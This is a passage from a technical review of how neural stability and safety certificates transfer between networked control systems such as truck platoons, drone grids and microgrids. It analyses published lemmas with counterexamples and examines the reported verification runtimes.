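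The matrix test does not allow local reuse, because it depends on the eigenvalues of the whole matrix Λ. For example, the chain's guarantee fails at five agents, even though every agent satisfies an inequality that already occurs in the chain of four. Local reuse is possible under a stricter requirement, that the entries in each row of Λ sum to a negative number, because a Metzler matrix with this property is Hurwitz at any size. In this chain, the rows of the inner agents sum to −1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.2, so the stricter requirement rejects even the chain of four, which passes the matrix test.

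When a barrier function depends on a whole neighbourhood, the two networks must match further out, to two steps from each agent, because of the two-hop problem.

### A separate map for each neighbourhood

Zhang and colleagues state their condition in Lemma 2. Each agent j of the new network must have a one-to-one map τⱼ that sends j and its neighbours to agents of the verified network. The map must send the neighbours of j exactly onto the neighbours of τⱼ(j), and j and τⱼ(j) must have the same dynamics. Agent j then takes over the controller and certificate of τⱼ(j). Since every agent has its own map, many new agents can match the same verified agent, so the new network can be larger than the verified one.

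If agents j and j′ share a neighbour ℓ, then the maps τⱼ and τⱼ′ must also assign the same certificate to ℓ. The lemma does not assume that this certificate equals the one ℓ receives from its own map, but the proof uses that equality.

The gap makes the printed lemma false. Let the verified network consist of two agents, only one of which reacts to the other:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 2x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂

Take V₁ = x₁², V₂ = 16x₂² and the gain function χ(a) = 9a/16. Whenever V₁ ≥ χ(V₂), |x₁| is at least 3|x₂|, and V₁ falls at a rate of at least ⅔V₁. V₂ always falls, so the certificate is valid. Now let the new network be

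ẏ₁ = −y₁ + 2y₂

ẏ₂ = −y₂ + 2y₁

This is the loop in which both states can grow like eᵗ, yet it satisfies the lemma's conditions. Each new agent has a map that sends the agent itself to verified agent 1 and its only neighbour to verified agent 2. Both maps are one-to-one and the dynamics match. The agreement condition holds trivially because the two new agents have no neighbour in common. The lemma therefore implies that y₁² and y₂² certify the loop. But the verified inequality used the certificate 16x₂² for the neighbour, and in the loop the coefficient of each neighbour's certificate is only a sixteenth of that.

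### From five trucks to n

The same gap appears when Zhang and colleagues illustrate the lemma by extending a platoon from five controlled trucks to n. One uncontrolled truck leads the platoon and another drives at the back. Trucks 2, 3 and 4 share a controller and a certificate, written here as M = V₂ = V₃ = V₄. Trucks 1 and 5 have certificates V₁ and V₅. The earlier problem with the platoon's goal remains, so suppose that the goal includes a common speed and that valid certificates exist.

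In the printed example, trucks 2 to n − 1 are all matched to truck 3 of the verified platoon, whose neighbours both have certificate M. This match is wrong for trucks 2 and n − 1, because each has an end truck as a neighbour.

| Truck in the new platoon | Printed match | Neighbours in the proof | Actual neighbours | Correct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | leader, M | leader, M | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | M, M | V₁, M | 2 |
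| 3 to n − 2 | 3 | M, M | M, M | 3 |
| n − 1 | 3 | M, M | M, V₅ | 4 |
| n | 5 | M, last truck | M, last truck | 5 |

The lemma's agreement condition does not detect this, because truck 1 is a neighbour of only one controlled truck, truck 2, so no second map can conflict with the assumption that truck 1 carries M. If V₁ is smaller than M at some states, the inequality for truck 2 may fail there.

The repair is to match truck 2 with truck 2 of the verified platoon, which does drive behind a truck with V₁, and truck n − 1 with truck 4. Every assumed certificate then equals the actual one. The controllers and certificates of the new platoon do not change, because trucks 2, 3 and 4 share theirs. The example's conclusion therefore holds, although the printed maps do not prove it.

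The table also shows why the verified platoon needs five trucks. With four, each of the two middle trucks is next to an end truck, so the verifier never checks a truck with M on both sides. A platoon of five or more contains such a truck. If all trucks shared one certificate, three would be enough: one behind the leader, one between two controlled trucks and one in front of the last truck.

### One map for the whole network

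In the September 2025 version of their work on string stability, Zhou and colleagues replace the local maps with a single map τ from the new network into the verified one. It must send each agent to an agent with the same dynamics, and send the agent's neighbours exactly onto the neighbours of its image. It must also be injective, so no two new agents share an image. If such a map exists, they call the new network substructure-isomorphic to the verified one. Each agent has only one image, so it cannot be assigned conflicting certificates, and the theorem avoids the gap in Lemma 2.

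As printed, the theorem requires an injective map from the new network's agents to those of the verified one. It therefore covers only networks that are at most as large as the verified one, and cannot extend a certificate from ten agents to 50, although Zhou and colleagues introduce it as a way to build certificates for large systems from those of smaller ones. The map's image must also contain all neighbours of its members. In a connected network where neighbours influence each other in both directions, only the whole network meets this condition, so the theorem covers only a relabelled copy. In a platoon where each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, it covers the first few vehicles of the verified platoon.

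The January 2026 version of the work on reach-while-avoid certificates uses the same definition. In it, Zhou and colleagues state that certificates can move to a larger system, but their proof only supports moving them from a network to a part of it. They obtain the new matrix by deleting rows and the corresponding columns from the verified Λ. A Hurwitz Metzler matrix stays Hurwitz when agents are removed this way, but not necessarily when agents are added.

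An algorithm in the 2025 work uses the map in the opposite direction, from a verified piece into the new network, so the new network can be larger. The condition on neighbours still applies, so the piece must contain every neighbour of its agents. In a platoon where each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, the algorithm can recognise a verified piece at the front but not in the middle, where the first vehicle of any piece has a neighbour outside it.

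The 2025 proof requires an injective map because it copies the state of the entire new network onto the verified one in a single step, which is impossible if two agents in different states share an image. But each local inequality involves only one agent and its neighbours, so one can copy one neighbourhood at a time. The map then needs to be injective only on each neighbourhood.

### Local maps that agree on every agent

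Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, return to a separate local map for each agent j, which must match the dynamics, the neighbours and, in this setting, the communication delays. Unlike in Lemma 2, the agreement condition compares the maps of j and j′ on every agent that belongs to both neighbourhoods, and it counts each agent as part of its own neighbourhood. The certificate used for an agent in a neighbour's conditions must therefore be the agent's own certificate.

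This condition catches the error in the truck example. Truck 1 belongs to its own neighbourhood and to truck 2's. Its own map assigns it V₁, but truck 2's printed map assigns it M, so the printed maps fail the condition. The repaired maps satisfy it. The unstable loop also fails the condition, because an agent's own map assigns it y² while its neighbour's map assigns it 16y².

The theorem also gives a new agent j a gain for each neighbour, equal to the gain between the two verified agents that j and the neighbour match. The row sums carry over to the new network, so the small-gain condition holds there too.

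The text introducing the definition calls the maps injective, but the definition itself omits this condition. Without it, several neighbours could match the same verified neighbour, each with its full gain, and the gains could then sum to more than 1. The theorem requires maps that are one-to-one on each neighbourhood, as in Lemma 2.

| Work | Map | Agreement on certificates | Can the new network be larger? |
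|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | one per neighbourhood | only on shared neighbours | yes, but the lemma is false as printed |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 and January 2026 | one for the network, injective | automatic | no |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026, on delays | one per neighbourhood | on every agent, including the agent itself | yes, if each map is one-to-one |

### Extra leaves on a star

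A star network shows what the one-to-one requirement prevents. One hub exchanges influence with m leaves, and the leaves do not affect each other. Let c be the state of the hub and xₗ that of leaf l:

c⁺ = 0.5c + 0.1·(x₁ + … + xₘ)

xₗ⁺ = 0.5xₗ + 0.4c

With the absolute value of each state as its certificate, the gains sum to 0.9 for a leaf and to 0.5 + 0.1m for a hub with m leaves. With four leaves, the hub's gains also sum to 0.9, so the star passes the test with ε = 0.1. A fifth leaf raises the hub's sum to 1.0, and the star fails the test. The star is still stable with five or six leaves, but with seven the error grows by about 3 per cent per step if all leaves move together.

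Each leaf's inequality involves only that leaf and the hub, so it still holds in the larger star, and the new leaves can reuse it. The hub's inequality changes because the hub now has more neighbours. Its seven leaves cannot be mapped one-to-one to the original four. If several leaves could map to the same original leaf, the certificate for four leaves could be applied to a hub with seven, and the instability would go undetected.

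Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a star to illustrate that agents within one network can share a certificate, so checking the hub and one leaf covers the other leaves. This holds for a star of fixed size, provided the hub's query includes all of its leaves. Adding more leaves requires checking the hub again.

The outcome depends on how the hub uses its inputs. If it multiplies the average of the leaves' states by 0.4, its gains sum to 0.9 for any number of leaves m, and a short calculation gives a proof for every network size. Exact transfer still does not apply, because the hub's dynamics are a different function for each m. If the hub ignores its leaves, as a leader that only broadcasts its state does, its inequality stays the same as followers are added, so any number of followers can reuse the certificate of one.

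### Graph fibrations

*Fibrations of graphs* (Boldi and Vigna, 2002) studies maps between directed graphs that preserve what each node receives. Under such a map, called a fibration, the arrows into a node correspond one to one to the arrows into its image, while the arrows out of a node are unrestricted. The broadcasting leader with 100 followers has a fibration onto a leader with one follower, because every follower receives one input, from the leader, and the leader receives none. A ring of six agents has a fibration onto a ring of three that winds around it twice. The injective maps that Zhou and colleagues define are also fibrations, but unnecessarily restricted ones.

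*Modular dynamical systems on networks* (DeVille and Lerman, 2015) connects fibrations with dynamics. If every agent in the large network has the same dynamics as its image in the small network and starts in the same state, the two states will always remain equal. Each trajectory of the small network therefore also occurs in the large one, where all agents that share an image are in the same state at all times. If the small network is unstable, so is the large one.

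The converse fails, because the large network also has trajectories in which those agents do not move in step. Take a ring in which each agent reacts to both neighbours:

ẋᵢ = −xᵢ − 0.7(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁)

In a ring of three agents, every error decays, the slowest like e⁻⁰·³ᵗ. In a ring of six, the errors can alternate in sign around the ring, which is impossible with three agents, and this pattern grows like e⁰·⁴ᵗ. Stability itself therefore does not transfer from three agents to six, although every agent has the same local structure.

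A certificate transfers even under the matrix test. For a verified Λ, the positive numbers sᵢ of the weighted maximum can be chosen so that every entry of Λs is negative. Each agent of the large network takes the number s of its image. Its inputs correspond one to one to those of its image and have the same gains, so its entry in the new product equals the image's entry and is also negative. This makes the new matrix Hurwitz. The weighted maximum of the certificate values also falls at a rate that does not depend on the number of agents. The ring of three therefore has no certificate of this kind, since one would prove the ring of six stable.

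Fibrations are stricter than local maps in one respect, because they give each agent a single image, while local maps can treat the same agent differently in different inequalities. In a platoon of ten trucks, truck 3 counts as truck 3 in its own inequality but as truck 2 in truck 4's. This causes no problem under a rule that works agent by agent, because trucks 2 and 3 both carry M. No fibration leads from ten trucks onto five, or from a chain of five agents onto a chain of four, so the matrix test can fail for the longer chain even though local maps exist.

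The composition rule thus determines how to compare the networks. Local maps with full agreement are enough for the row-sum rule, but the matrix test needs either a fibration or a negative sum in every row.

### Tests with 100 trucks and 100 drones

Zhang and colleagues trained controllers and certificates on five trucks and on a 2 × 2 grid of drones, then used them without further training on 100 trucks and on a 10 × 10 grid of drones. They compared the controllers' rewards (higher is better) with those of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller designed for linear systems, and MAPPO, a multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm.

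| Network | Local certificates | LQR | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trucks | 2,055 | 1,895 | 1,881 |
| 100 trucks | 1,920 | 1,813 | 1,817 |
| 2 × 2 drones | 1,714 | 1,209 | 1,549 |
| 10 × 10 drones | 44,723 | 44,184 | 26,594 |

The controllers with local certificates had the highest reward in every row. Their lead over LQR shrank from 8 to 6 per cent for trucks and from 42 to 1 per cent for drones. MAPPO did worst on the large drone grid, and its results there varied widely between runs. The reward totals for the two grids are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a row.

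The controllers still work in much larger networks, at least in simulation. The runs lasted 500 steps, or 5 seconds for the trucks and 15 seconds for the drones. Five seconds is little time for a disturbance to travel along 100 trucks.

Since the certificates were unverified, these tests did not transfer a proof. Even with verified certificates, the lemma would not apply to most of the drones. Every drone in a 2 × 2 grid has two neighbours, but in the 10 × 10 grid, 64 drones have four and 32 have three. No one-to-one map can send these to a drone with two neighbours, so only the four corner drones have a possible match. A 3 × 3 grid would contain every kind of neighbourhood found in a larger grid, since it has corners, edges and a centre. Agreement would then be automatic, because all the drones share one certificate.

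Reusing a certificate saves training time in any case. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training a centralised controller for the 10 × 10 grid would take about 250 hours.

### From three vehicles to 300

In work from January 2026, Zhou and colleagues trained controllers and certificates for a platoon with three followers and verified them with the verifier Marabou. They compared two ways of obtaining controllers and certificates for longer platoons: full retraining, which starts again for each length, and reuse, which copies the controllers and certificates of the three followers.

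| Vehicles | Full retraining | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,223 s | 2,223 s |
| 6 | 7,207 s | not reported |
| 30 | timed out | 2,223 s |
| 300 | timed out | 2,223 s |

Doubling the platoon from three vehicles to six more than tripled the time for full retraining. One likely reason is that all vehicles share their states, so each controller in a longer platoon has more inputs, and there are more queries and each is larger.

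Reuse keeps the computation time constant because only the three-vehicle case is computed, and longer platoons require no further training or queries. The table therefore lists the same time for all three lengths, with the same spread of 314 seconds. The time would also be the same for 3,000 vehicles, or for a network to which the certificates do not apply. These figures measure the time saved if reuse is valid, which depends entirely on the theorem.

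The theorem in that paper does not cover this case, because there is no injective map from 300 vehicles into three. Local maps alone would not extend the theorem to it, because the paper uses the matrix test. The controllers in the small platoon also take the states of all three vehicles as input, so they cannot take the states of 300.

A modified design could make it sound to extend the stability result from three followers to 300. All followers would share one controller and one certificate, and each vehicle in the middle would receive the states of the leader, the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind. Vehicles 2 to 299 would then match vehicle 2 of the small platoon. Vehicles 1 and 300 would match its vehicles 1 and 3, provided they also receive the same inputs. If each row of Λ has a negative sum, the verified inequalities prove stability for a platoon of any length. Collision avoidance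 would require verifying a longer platoon, because the barrier inequalities involve vehicles up to two places away in each direction, and no follower in a platoon of three has two followers ahead of it and two behind.

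## Reducing a network to the agents that must be checked

Local structure also repeats within a single network, so one proof can cover many of its agents. For example, a platoon of 50 vehicles may need far fewer than 50 checks.

### Three ways to shorten the list

In their work on string stability, Zhou and colleagues reduce the network before verifying it. Their Algorithm 3 starts with a list of all agents and shortens it in three steps.

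1. It removes parts of the network that match a piece in a library of verified pieces. These agents take over the piece's certificates.
2. It sorts the remaining agents into classes of equivalent agents and keeps one representative of each class.
3. It removes verified parts that no outside agent influences.

The verifier then checks only the agents still on the list. Each query includes the certificates of the agent's neighbours, whether or not those neighbours are on the list. In a ring, the list may shrink to one agent, but the query for that agent still involves its two neighbours.

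The first step can miss repetitions, because a piece matches only if it contains every neighbour of its agents. Suppose a leader broadcasts its state to 100 followers, and the library contains a leader with one follower. The first match removes the leader and one follower from the list. The other 99 followers can no longer match, because the leader is gone. The second step then keeps one of them to check, although its inequality has already been proved. The result is therefore not always the smallest possible network, although Zhou and colleagues call it a minimum verification network.

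The second step must compare agents in the complete network, not in what remains after the first step. Suppose two identical followers drive behind a truck and a car respectively, and the library covers the truck and the car. Once the first step removes the truck and the car, the followers look the same. But one follower's inequality contains the truck's certificate and the other's contains the car's, so a proof for one does not apply to the other.

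Pieces from different sources may also have different constants. The guarantee for the whole network then uses the smallest ε, the largest ψ and the loosest bounds α₁ and α₂.

### Equivalent agents can share a certificate

A symmetry of a network is a rearrangement of its agents in which each agent takes the place of one with the same dynamics, and its neighbours take the places of the replaced agent's neighbours, in the same roles. Two agents are equivalent if some symmetry moves one to the place of the other. All agents equivalent to a given one form its class, or orbit. We also assume that equivalent agents have the same operating region and the same range of disturbances.

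Suppose the network has a row-sum certificate in which equivalent agents may have different functions Vᵢ. Then it also has one in which they share a function, namely

Wᵢ(x) = max Vₗ(x) over all agents l in the class of i.

To prove this, let i′ be any agent in the class of i. A symmetry moves i to i′ and each neighbour j of i to a neighbour j′ of i′. The verified inequality of i′ holds for all states in its region, so it also holds for the current states of i and its neighbours:

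Vᵢ′(xᵢ⁺) ≤ Σ γᵢ′ⱼ′ Vⱼ′(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|, summed over j = i and all neighbours j of i.

The next state here is xᵢ⁺ because i and i′ have the same dynamics. Now let i′ be the agent whose function is largest at xᵢ⁺, so that the left side equals Wᵢ(xᵢ⁺). On the right, j′ is in the class of j, so Vⱼ′(xⱼ) is at most Wⱼ(xⱼ). Hence

Wᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ Σ γᵢ′ⱼ′ Wⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|.

These gains form a row of the verified network's gain matrix, so they sum to at most 1 − ε. Each Wᵢ also lies between α₁ and α₂, because every Vₗ does. This completes the proof.

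The printed proof by Zhou and colleagues takes the maximum over repeated applications of a single symmetry, which may not reach the whole class. For example, four identical agents might sit at the corners of a rectangle, with stronger coupling along the short sides than along the long ones. Two reflections and a half-turn make all four agents equivalent, but each of these symmetries swaps the agents in pairs, so repeating one of them links an agent to only one other. The printed proof therefore gives two shared functions instead of one. Taking the maximum over the whole class fixes the proof.

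### Gains that vary with the state

The gains in the last inequality depend on i′, which depends on the next state. Suppose two equivalent agents have one neighbour each. The first agent's gains are 0.8 for itself and 0.1 for its neighbour, and the second agent's are 0.6 and 0.3. The first pair applies where the first agent's function is larger at the next state, and the second applies elsewhere. Each pair sums to 0.9, but taking the larger gain in each position gives 0.8 and 0.3, which sum to 1.1.

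The row-sum theorem assumes fixed gains, so the functions Wᵢ do not strictly satisfy its hypotheses. Its conclusion still holds because the composition proof replaces every certificate value with the largest value in the network, M(k). The proof then depends only on the sum of the gains, and the step M(k+1) ≤ (1 − ε)·M(k) + ψD follows as before.

The difference can matter in training, where a search with fixed gains might miss a shared certificate that exists. One can avoid this by checking a weaker condition:

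Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ (1 − ε)·max Vⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|, with the maximum over j = i and all neighbours j.

Every row-sum certificate satisfies this condition, and so do the functions Wᵢ. The condition is sufficient for the composition proof. A ReLU network can compute a maximum exactly, so the same verifiers can handle the query.

Equivalent agents with the same functions and gains have the same inequality, so checking one representative is sound even without this theorem. The theorem shows that a search restricted to shared functions can succeed whenever an unrestricted one can, but it does not bound the size of the shared function. For a class of 50 agents, Wᵢ may be the maximum of 50 trained networks, which a single network of the original size may be unable to represent.

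### Classes in a ring, a star and a chain

In a ring of identical agents, a rotation can move any agent to the place of any other, so all the agents belong to one class and one check covers a ring of any size. A star has two classes, the hub and the leaves, but the hub's query includes every leaf. With 49 leaves and two state variables per agent, that query has 100 inputs, not counting any disturbance.

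Chains have much less symmetry. If each agent reacts equally to the agents before and after it, the only symmetry besides leaving everything in place is reversing the chain. This pairs the first agent with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on, so 50 agents form 25 classes. If each agent reacts only to the one ahead, reversal is no longer a symmetry. The first agent is the only one that reacts to no other, so every symmetry must leave it in place, and therefore its follower and every agent behind that. A one-way platoon of 50 vehicles therefore has 50 classes, and the second step of the algorithm removes no agents.

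A single different agent can have a similar effect. If one agent in a ring of 50 is heavier than the rest, two of the others are equivalent only if they are the same distance from it, so the ring has 26 classes.

| Network of 50 agents | Classes | Checks if all agents share one certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 |
| Ring with one different agent | 26 | 2 |
| Star | 2 | 2 |
| Two-way chain | 25 | 2 |
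| One-way chain | 50 | 2 |

The last column counts the distinct inequalities when all agents share the same function and agents with the same dynamics share the same gains. The one-way chain has two, one for the first agent and one that all followers share. This sharing relies on the local maps from the previous section, not on symmetry, and it can fail even when the agents have separate certificates. For example, each finite doubling chain from earlier has a row-sum certificate with functions that shrink along the chain. If all agents shared one function, the same bound would hold for chains of every length, but no such bound exists.

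Trees fall between these cases. In a balanced binary tree with ten levels and identical agents on each level, the 1,023 agents form only ten classes. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a small tree in which they check three agents.

### Why controllers must match

These definitions use the closed-loop dynamics, which include the controller. Two identical vehicles are therefore not equivalent if their neural controllers have different weights. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues assume that all agents in a network with controllers use the same control law. It is enough for equivalent agents to share a control law, so a hub may have a different controller from its leaves.

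Controllers must be the same before the verifier runs because, unlike certificates, they cannot be merged afterward by taking a maximum. For example, suppose two agents with xᵢ⁺ = 0.5xᵢ + uᵢ use different controllers, u₁ = 2x₂ and u₂ = 0.05x₁. With V₁ = |x₁| and V₂ = 6|x₂|, the gains sum to about 0.83 for the first agent and 0.8 for the second, so the pair is stable. The physical agents are interchangeable, but if both use the first controller, equal errors grow by a factor of 2.5 at every step.

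### Finding the classes

Zhou and colleagues do not say how to compute the classes. Finding exact symmetries is closely related to testing whether two graphs have the same structure, and most practical tools for that problem repeatedly apply a simpler method, colour refinement.

Colour refinement first gives agents the same colour if they have the same dynamics and controller. It then repeatedly separates agents of the same colour that have different numbers of neighbours of some colour, until nothing changes. In a two-way chain of five agents that start with the same colour, the first round separates the two end agents, which have only one neighbour each. The second round separates the middle agent from the two beside it, because each of those has an end agent as a neighbour. The three resulting colours are the three classes. In a one-way chain of five, each round separates one more agent,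 starting at the front, and after four rounds all agents have different colours.

*Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement* (Berkholz, Bonsma and Grohe, 2015) gives an algorithm that takes time proportional to (n + m)·log n for n agents and m connections. With 10,000 agents and 20,000 connections, this is about 400,000 basic steps, up to a constant factor. The algorithm also handles directed networks and coloured connections, which can represent the roles of neighbours. An agent's colour must depend on the agents that influence it, not on those it influences. *Constructing directed networks with a desired minimum balanced coloring* (2025) uses this version, which counts incoming connections.

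Symmetries preserve colours, so equivalent agents always end up with the same colour. However, agents can share a colour without being equivalent. Berkholz and colleagues give the example of a ring of six agents and two separate triangles. Every agent gets the same colour because each has two neighbours, but no symmetry moves an agent from the ring to a triangle.

This failure does not affect row-sum certificates. The proof above needs only that i and i′ have the same dynamics and that their neighbours match one to one in role and class, which holds for agents of the same colour if the colouring accounts for roles. Taking the maximum over all agents of one colour therefore also gives a valid shared certificate, and one check per colour is enough.

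Software verification uses the same idea, called balance. Namjoshi (2013), in *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces*, calls two processes balanced if their connections match and the processes that can affect them are themselves balanced. The second condition is needed because what one can prove about a process depends on what one can prove about its neighbours. For processes on a ring that compete for shared resources, a standard model checker ran out of memory at about ten processes, while a calculation with one local condition per process handled 3,000 in about a second. With balance, analysing a single process is enough for a ring of any size. Namjoshi and Trefler (2019), in *Symmetry Reduction for the Local Mu-Calculus*, extend the method from safety to properties such as a waiting process eventually getting its resources.

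Irregular networks gain little from these reductions. Berkholz and colleagues cite a result by Babai, Erdős and Selkow that colour refinement gives every node its own colour in almost all random graphs. The reductions save work mainly in networks that engineers have built from repeated parts.

Matching pieces from a library can be much harder, because finding a copy of one graph inside another is NP-complete in general. There are about 254 million ways to place five labelled agents among 50, and the number grows quickly with the size of the piece. The search is easier when a piece must contain all its neighbours. If neighbours have labelled roles, choosing the counterpart of one agent also determines the counterparts of its neighbours, of their neighbours and so on. In a one-way platoon of 50 vehicles, choosing the counterpart of a piece's last vehicle determines the whole match, so there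 are at most 50 places to try.

### Adding a follower to a verified platoon

The third step of the algorithm also applies to a network that grows. Suppose a new vehicle joins the back of a verified platoon in which each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead. None of the existing inequalities contains the newcomer's state, so all of them remain true. Only the newcomer's inequality is missing:

V_new(x_new⁺) ≤ γ·V_new(x_new) + γ′·V_last(x_last) + ψ|d_new|.

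The function V_last is already fixed, and training may change only V_new, the two gains and the newcomer's controller. If the two gains sum to at most 1 − ε and V_new satisfies its bounds, the longer platoon is certified. Several agents can join this way, even if they influence one another, as long as none influences the old platoon.

The newcomer must also satisfy the same bounds α₁ and α₂ as the existing vehicles. Otherwise, repeated additions can produce the distorted scales described earlier. Suppose each follower obeys

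xᵢ⁺ = 0.9xᵢ + 0.1xᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ,

and the last verified vehicle has the certificate |x|. If each newcomer uses half its predecessor's function, every check passes with ε = 0.05, but the guaranteed bound on the newest vehicle's error doubles with each addition. A shared lower bound α₁(|x|) = |x| rules out the first newcomer's function, 0.5|x|.

### When the existing agents react to the newcomer

The reduction requires one-way influence. When Zhou and colleagues describe part of a network in isolation, they set the states of missing neighbours to zero, so an agent is verified only for the case where those neighbours are exactly at their targets.

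Take a single agent with x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁, for which V₁ = |x₁| is a certificate. A second agent joins, and the two influence each other:

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂

x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + 0.8x₁

With V₂ = 0.5|x₂|, the new agent's gains are 0.5 and 0.4, so it passes its own check, as the first agent did when it was alone. But from x₁ = x₂ = 1, both errors grow by 30 per cent per step. The first agent's inequality now needs a term for the new agent, and the gain in that term would be 1.6 with this V₂.

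The remedy is to recheck every existing agent that reacts to the newcomer. With couplings of 0.3 instead of 0.8 and V₂ = |x₂|, each agent's gains sum to 0.8 and the pair passes. The other agents need no recheck unless rechecking changes a certificate that appears in their inequalities. If it does, the rechecking spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Contracts, covered in later sections, limit this spread by fixing in advance how much agents may affect each other.

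Adding a truck to the back of Zhang and colleagues' two-way platoon changes the inequality for the truck in front of it. Microgrids also have two-way influence, because the power flowing between two inverters depends on both their phase angles.

### Running times for large networks

Zhou and colleagues tested the reduction on platoons of automated and human-driven vehicles, on drone formations and on microgrids. They compared it with training and verifying every agent, under a four-hour time limit. The times are in seconds, averaged over three runs.

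| Network | Agents | Full, total | Reduced, training | Reduced, verification | Reduced, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 1,773 | 1,066 | 41 | 1,108 |
| Platoon | 50 | timed out | 1,072 | 47 | 1,108 |
| Drones | 6 | timed out | 411 | 785 | 1,200 |
| Drones | 20 | timed out | 414 | 791 | 1,210 |
| Microgrid | 10 | timed out | 392 | 521 | 920 |
| Microgrid | 50 | timed out | 436 | 614 | 1,051 |

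For ten vehicles, the reduction cut verification from 138 to 41 seconds and the total by 38 per cent. For 50 vehicles, the training and verification times add up to 1,119 seconds, not the printed 1,108, which may have been copied from the row above. Zhou and colleagues describe the training time as an average per epoch (one pass through the data). At 1,633 seconds per epoch, nine epochs of the full method would take over four hours, so the figures are more likely total training times. Their later work on delays also reports nearly constant running times as networks grow.

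The nearly constant times suggest that the reduced list of agents was about as long for large networks as for small ones, but Zhou and colleagues do not report its length. Their definition of equivalence cannot explain the result for the platoon, because a one-way platoon of 50 vehicles has 50 equivalence classes. Probably all automated vehicles shared one certificate and all human-driven vehicles another. Each follower would then have one of four kinds of inequality, depending on its own type and the type of the vehicle ahead, apart from any special case right behind the leader. Local maps that agree on every agent justify this kind of sharing, but the injective maps in the paper do not.

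The timeouts also make the baseline hard to interpret. If training time grew in proportion to the number of vehicles, the result for ten vehicles implies that 50 would take about 8,900 seconds, well under the limit of 14,400. Full training of six drones timed out, although four drones took only 706 seconds in the test described below. Something other than the number of checks must have slowed the full method. Perhaps training more functions separately takes more rounds of counterexamples before all of them pass. Much of the saving may therefore come from sharing functions during training, rather than from skipping checks. A comparison that shared the functions but still verified every agent would have separated the two effects.

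### Running times for added agents

In a second test, Zhou and colleagues added five vehicles to a verified platoon of five, and one drone to a verified formation of three. They compared full retraining with a method that keeps the existing controllers and trains only the new part. The times, in seconds, are again averages of three runs.

| Network | Method | Training | Verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
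| Platoon, 5 + 5 | Full | 1,632 | 236 | 1,868 |
| Platoon, 5 + 5 | Added part only | 1,592 | 61 | 1,653 |
| Drones, 3 + 1 | Full | 200 | 505 | 706 |
| Drones, 3 + 1 | Added part only | 251 | 108 | 360 |

Verification time fell by 74 per cent for the platoon and 79 per cent for the drones. Total time fell by 49 per cent for the drones but only 12 per cent for the platoon, where training takes up most of the time. Training only the five new vehicles took almost as long as training all ten.

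Three runs are too few to be sure of the smaller differences. The platoon's total time fell by 215 seconds, less than the standard deviation of 227 seconds among the full runs. Full verification of a ten-vehicle platoon averaged 138 seconds in the first test and 236 in the second. The difference between a timeout and 20 minutes is far too large for this kind of variation to explain.

The tests used simulated agents, so agents of one type could follow exactly the same equations. Real vehicles differ in mass, tyres and brakes. Under the exact definition, a vehicle that is 1 per cent heavier than the others forms a separate class, so the running times do not show how much time the reduction would save for a real fleet.

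Zhou and colleagues also do not report verifying the agents that the reduction skipped. In the platoon, fully verifying ten vehicles took about 14 seconds per vehicle, including any repeated rounds, so a verifier could check all 50 in roughly 12 minutes. An engineer could therefore use shared functions to speed up training and then check every vehicle, so that the guarantee would no longer depend on having identified the classes correctly.

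## One certificate for agents that differ in their parameters

A certificate that transfers only between exactly matching agents cannot cover vehicles with different masses or engine delays, or human drivers with different styles. Covering them requires a certificate that holds for a range of parameters, and two methods can provide one with finitely many checks. The first, corner checks, verifies the extreme parameter values and extends the result to all values between them. The second verifies that one agent satisfies the certificate's conditions with a margin, then calculates how far another agent can deviate from it before the margin is used up.

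### Corner checks in continuous time

Dynamics are affine in their parameters if they are a sum of fixed functions of the states and inputs, each multiplied by a parameter or a constant. Force divided by mass is affine in 1/m but not in the mass m, so 1/m can serve as the parameter. An engine with time constant τ changes the vehicle's acceleration a at the rate (u − a)/τ, which is affine in 1/τ. A common model of human drivers sets the acceleration to κ times the gap between desired and actual speed, plus λ times the speed difference to the vehicle ahead. This is affine in κ and λ, but usually not in the preferred spacing, which enters through a nonlinear function.

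Suppose the parameter vector β lies in a polytope with corners β₁, …, βₘ. Then β is a weighted average Σ λₖβₖ, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Lemma 3 of Zhang and colleagues concludes that a certificate that satisfies their conditions at every corner also satisfies them at β. For fixed states and a fixed controller, affine dynamics give fᵢ(β) = Σ λₖfᵢ(βₖ). The derivative of Vᵢ is its gradient multiplied by fᵢ, so

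V̇ᵢ(β) = Σ λₖ·V̇ᵢ(βₖ) ≤ Σ λₖ·(−αᵢVᵢ) = −αᵢVᵢ.

The condition under which Vᵢ must decrease, Vᵢ ≥ max χᵢⱼ(Vⱼ), does not contain β, so it holds at the same states for all parameters, which completes the proof. The argument applies at each instant separately, so β may change while the agents move.

Zhang and colleagues apply the lemma to the speed v₀ of the uncontrolled lead truck, which enters the first truck's spacing equation as v₀ − v₁. Checks at the lowest and highest speeds cover all speeds between only if the same certificate works at both. But their goal of equal spacing needs a common target speed, as explained earlier, and that speed is v₀ itself. A certificate for the lowest speed is therefore zero only when the trucks drive at that speed, so it cannot also serve the highest. One can instead measure all speeds relative to v₀ and give the controllers these relative speeds. A constant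 v₀ then drops out of the equations, and no corner check is needed.

### Convex certificates in discrete time

In discrete time, checking only the corners can miss a violation even when the dynamics are affine in the parameters. Suppose the next state is 1 at one corner and 3 at the other, V is 1 at both of these states, and the inequality requires V at the next state to be at most 1.5. Both corners pass, but halfway between them the next state is 2, and if V(2) = 2, the inequality fails. In continuous time, only the slope of V at the current state matters, so its values at other states can't cause this failure.

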